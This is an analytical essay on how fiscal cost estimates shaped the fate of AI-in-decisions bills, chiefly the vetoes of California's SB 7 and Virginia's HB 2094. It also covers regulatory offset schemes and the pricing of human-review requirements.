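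Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October. He objected that employers would have to notify workers about "even the most innocuous tools", and that the bill restricted the use of customer ratings too broadly. He also wanted to see how well the privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding new ones. He gave no cost figure and did not mention the state budget.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026) includes limits on using software for dismissals and a notice after its use, but not the advance notice that Newsom disliked or an appeal. This time the staff revised the estimate after a committee amended the bill in May. The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

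### Virginia's HB 2094

The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) gave a smaller estimate of $425,475 a year, for two lawyers and an investigator in the Attorney General's office. It estimated no cost in the current budget because the law would not start until July 2026. It correctly includes no reviewers, since the bill did not apply to government bodies, but it also leaves out the costs to businesses, which would have paid for all the reviews.

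Opponents used this gap. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, told legislators that the state would probably need far more than three officials, and that no agency had studied what the bill would cost businesses. The second complaint was fair, and without an official figure, lobby groups supplied their own. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) warned that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, and large corporations more than $10 million. The top of the small-business range is fifty times the bottom, so a small firm could learn very little from it about its own costs.

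The largest figure came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News (*Virginia leads the country in tech talent*, 2025) that complying could cost the state's AI businesses $290 million. The article doesn't explain the calculation, but $290 million is 17 per cent of the $1.71 billion it gives as the value of Virginia's AI sector. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of complying with the EU's requirements at the same percentage of a system's price.

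This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the group made Mueller's mistake of applying the cost of high-risk systems to all AI. The EU percentage would also be a poor guide to costs in Virginia, because it covers technical requirements that HB 2094 did not contain.

The bill passed the Senate by 21 votes to 19, and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed it on 24 March 2025. His *Governor's Veto* (2025) calls the bill an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments. Youngkin also argued that existing laws protected consumers and that the bill's rigid framework did not suit a fast-moving industry. Like Newsom, he gave no cost figure.

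| | California SB 7 | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| State's cost of enforcement | At least $570,000 a year | $425,475 a year |
| State's cost as an employer or deployer | $3 million a year, as an illustration | None, because the bill excluded government |
| Official estimate for private businesses | None | None |
| Opponents' main argument about cost | Lawsuits and new procedures for employers of every size | $290 million for the AI sector |
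| Main reasons for the veto | Overbroad notices and limits, privacy rules on the way | Burden on small firms, existing laws, rigid framework |
| Cost figure in the veto message | None | None |

### Did the numbers cause the changes?

Showing that a cost figure weakened a law takes more than finding a high estimate and a weak law. The figure should have come before the change, the change should have removed the expensive parts of the law, and the people who made the change should have had some reason to care about that figure.

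The removal of appeals from SB 7 comes closest to a case of cost figures weakening a requirement. It happened within about three weeks of a fiscal analysis that listed appeals as one source of agencies' costs. Counties were also among the bill's opponents, and according to the same analysis, local governments would face "likely significant" costs that the state would not reimburse.

But legislators could plausibly have dropped appeals as part of a bargain with the employers' coalition, regardless of the analysis. The coalition had objected to the right to correct data and to private lawsuits, and the Assembly removed both. If legislators had mainly wanted to save the state money, someone would probably have worked out how much the amendments saved.

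The argument about cost also predated the fiscal analysis. CalChamber's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025) had labelled SB 7 a "Cost Driver" in June, two months earlier, without giving an amount. When Newsom vetoed the bill, CalChamber (2025) praised him for hearing objections to the bill's "sweeping approach" and did not mention cost.

The official estimates do even less to explain the veto in Virginia. An annual cost of $425,475 is tiny for a state, and none of it fell in the current budget. Youngkin clearly cared about the cost to businesses, and the lobby groups' figures may have reinforced that concern. But *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) notes that he could have proposed amendments, and Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* says the bill had no exemption for small firms. He could have proposed adding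 one, and his decision not to suggests that he objected to more than the burden on small firms.

Cost figures have more clearly influenced some laws elsewhere, though usually alongside other pressures. Colorado's governor cited a cost of nearly $5 million when he put the state's AI law on the agenda of a special session, and the EU's legislators gave rising implementation costs as a reason for their delay. CalMatters (2025) reports that the cost of compliance or enforcement had previously stalled rules on AI in employment.

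Industry pressure is consistent with both vetoes, but its influence is hard to separate from that of cost because businesses supply many of the cost figures. It does not fully explain the Virginia veto, because some consumer advocates also opposed the bill. EPIC was pleased by the veto because it thought the bill had too many loopholes.

**Federal opposition** to AI regulation fits the Virginia case well as an explanation. President Trump had issued an order to remove barriers to AI development less than a month before the Virginia Senate voted, and Youngkin is also a Republican. Federal opposition is a weak explanation for SB 7, because Newsom is a Democrat and gave reasons specific to the bill.

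In California, CalChamber warned that SB 7 would lead to expensive lawsuits by workers, and in Virginia, Kovacevich predicted that courts would dismantle HB 2094. But SB 7 had lost its private right to sue by the time Newsom vetoed it, and HB 2094 never had one. Colorado's legislature postponed the state's AI law months before a federal court blocked its enforcement, so the court order cannot have caused the postponement.

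Unclear or broad definitions best explain Newsom's veto of SB 7, which covered software that merely assists a decision, even on matters as minor as scheduling. CSIS found a similar problem in Virginia, where the definition of AI left out a passage on autonomy and so might have covered decades-old software. A broader definition also raises costs by covering more systems, so a governor who calls a bill too broad may be worried about expense without saying so.

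**Missing technical standards** help to explain the EU's delay but not the veto in Virginia. HB 2094 named two existing standards for managing AI risks and presumed that companies following them complied with the related requirements. Following a standard can be expensive in itself, however. CSIS asks readers to imagine a public school working through one that is fifty pages long. (The bill's exclusion of government bodies would probably have spared the school.)

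The cost of the privacy rules may have indirectly affected SB 7, even though nobody quoted a cost figure in the debate over the bill. In April 2025 Newsom urged the privacy agency not to go too far, and CalMatters reports that the agency weakened its rules under pressure from him, legislators and business groups. In October he cited the forthcoming rules as a reason not to sign SB 7.

### Assessments, targets and offsets

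Studies of other kinds of regulation suggest that writing an impact assessment can change a rule. In a study of 12 US rules cited by Harrington and colleagues, agencies made cost-saving changes to every rule while developing it. The study had no comparison group of rules written without an assessment, so agencies might have made many of the same changes anyway. Cost-saving changes also do not necessarily weaken a rule. Letting factories trade pollution permits can achieve the same reduction in pollution for less money, whereas cutting a human review from ten minutes to one usually gives the applicant less protection.

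Targets for reducing burdens create a stronger incentive to cut requirements, because officials have to find savings before they know which duties are wasteful. The Dutch government's plan to cut paperwork costs by a quarter worked this way. The European Commission has adopted similar targets of 25 per cent for all companies and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. An official who removes a duty gets credit for the hours saved, and nobody deducts the harm to people who lose protection. Officials may then use the cost estimate to justify a cut they already wanted to make to meet the target.

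Rules that require governments to cut an old burden for each new one affect which version of a duty they choose. Suppose a government wants to give human review to refused applicants at 1,000 lenders like the hypothetical one. Hearing appeals would cost €16 million a year, and checking every refusal would cost about €107 million. If the government must offset the whole cost, it has to remove about €91 million more in old burdens to choose the stricter version, even if the extra checks would prevent harm worth far more.

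The strength of the requirements also depends on which costs count as a burden. The Commission's "one in, one out" scheme focuses on administrative costs, so a duty to keep a log of reviews would need an offset, while the hours spent reviewing might not. That could protect the reviews, but it also gives officials a reason to cut the records that would show whether anyone did them properly.

The United States went further in January 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. The order limits the number of rules as well as their cost, so an agency that wants to introduce a cheap right to appeal must still identify ten rules to repeal. The order applies only to federal agencies and did not directly bind the legislatures of Virginia or California.

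The two vetoes did not test these schemes, and evidence on paperwork or pollution may not carry over to human review. Still, the incentives are fairly clear, and they all favour a version of the duty that appears cheap in the estimates.

### The argument for putting a price on the duty

Cost estimates can show that a requirement costs small firms a lot and helps hardly anyone. For example, a landlord in Virginia might use screening software for 100 applicants a year and refuse 20 of them. HB 2094 would have required the landlord to write a risk management policy, assess the software's impact before using it and keep records of the assessment for years. If this cost $10,000 a year, the lowest figure the Virginia Institute for Public Policy gave, it would come to $500 for each refused applicant.

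Human review would be a small part of that $10,000 a year. Even if all 20 applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the reviews would cost about $430 a year at a California compliance officer's wage. An appeal might well correct a wrong refusal, but it is much less clear how the other $9,570 would help the applicant.

An itemised estimate would let a legislator keep the appeal requirement but drop most of the paperwork for small landlords. Colorado did something similar in 2026, when it abolished annual impact assessments but kept a right to human review. Without an estimate, a small landlord's complaint about costs sounds the same as a large company's, and a governor may veto the whole bill to spare the landlord.

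The example also shows why a single total is less useful than a breakdown. A legislator who knows only that the bill costs $10,000 per landlord cannot tell that the appeals are cheap.

### The argument that prices bias the result

Critics can accept every number in a cost estimate and still object to how people use it. If an official lists a law's cost as "€5 million" and its benefit as "greater fairness," a legislator can add up the costs of several laws but not the benefits. This makes the costs look more certain than they are and the benefits look optional.

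This also happens outside AI. A table by the Council of the EU lists the costs and benefits of proposed laws. For the digital euro, a planned public currency, the benefits "are not quantified", and the table describes them in words, such as better privacy and more choice in how to pay. Officials had no real estimate of the costs either, but for these they used a range of €2.5 billion to €5.4 billion from the assessment of a law on instant payments.

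In Virginia, opponents put the cost of HB 2094 at $290 million, while the official statement included no estimate of how many people the software wrongly refused or what that cost them. The bill's defenders could criticise that figure but had no official number to weigh against it.

The bias is real, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Neither governor quoted a number, so the two vetoes don't show that cost figures counted for more than arguments without numbers. The EU adopted the AI Act even though its assessment put no price on the benefits. Pricing the benefits doesn't guarantee that a requirement will survive, either. California's privacy agency claimed that its package would save nearly twenty times what it cost, yet it still narrowed the rules on automated decisions, although none of the claimed savings came from those rules.

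Both arguments support more detailed estimates. The landlord's case is a reason to price documents and reviews separately, and the critics' case is a reason to at least count the people whom reviewers would help. A total cost alone is easy to quote but does little to help legislators decide which requirements to keep.

### When a low estimate weakens the duty

Supporters of a bill usually want a low estimate, but if the bill passes, that estimate can become the budget. A benefits office that has to absorb the cost of appeals may then shorten each review, which weakens the protection even though the law hasn't changed.

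A high cost estimate tends to weaken a review requirement before it passes, while a low estimate tends to weaken it afterwards. This later weakening is harder to notice because no legislator votes for it and no governor has to explain it. It can also give critics an argument for repeal, since a 30-second review will rarely correct anything and they can call it a waste of money.

Managers at private companies may also budget for only the review time given in an official estimate, however short. Their companies can then cite the government's figure to defend what they spent.

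The Labor Commissioner's office estimated that enforcing California's SB 7 would have cost at least $570,000 a year, and more if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints. California has nearly 17 million wage and salary workers, so if one in 100,000 complained each year, the office would have received 170 complaints. If $570,000 pays for handling three dozen, handling all 170 at the same average cost would take about $2.7 million. With only the minimum budget, the other 134 workers would have had to wait for the office to investigate whether a person had really reviewed their dismissal.
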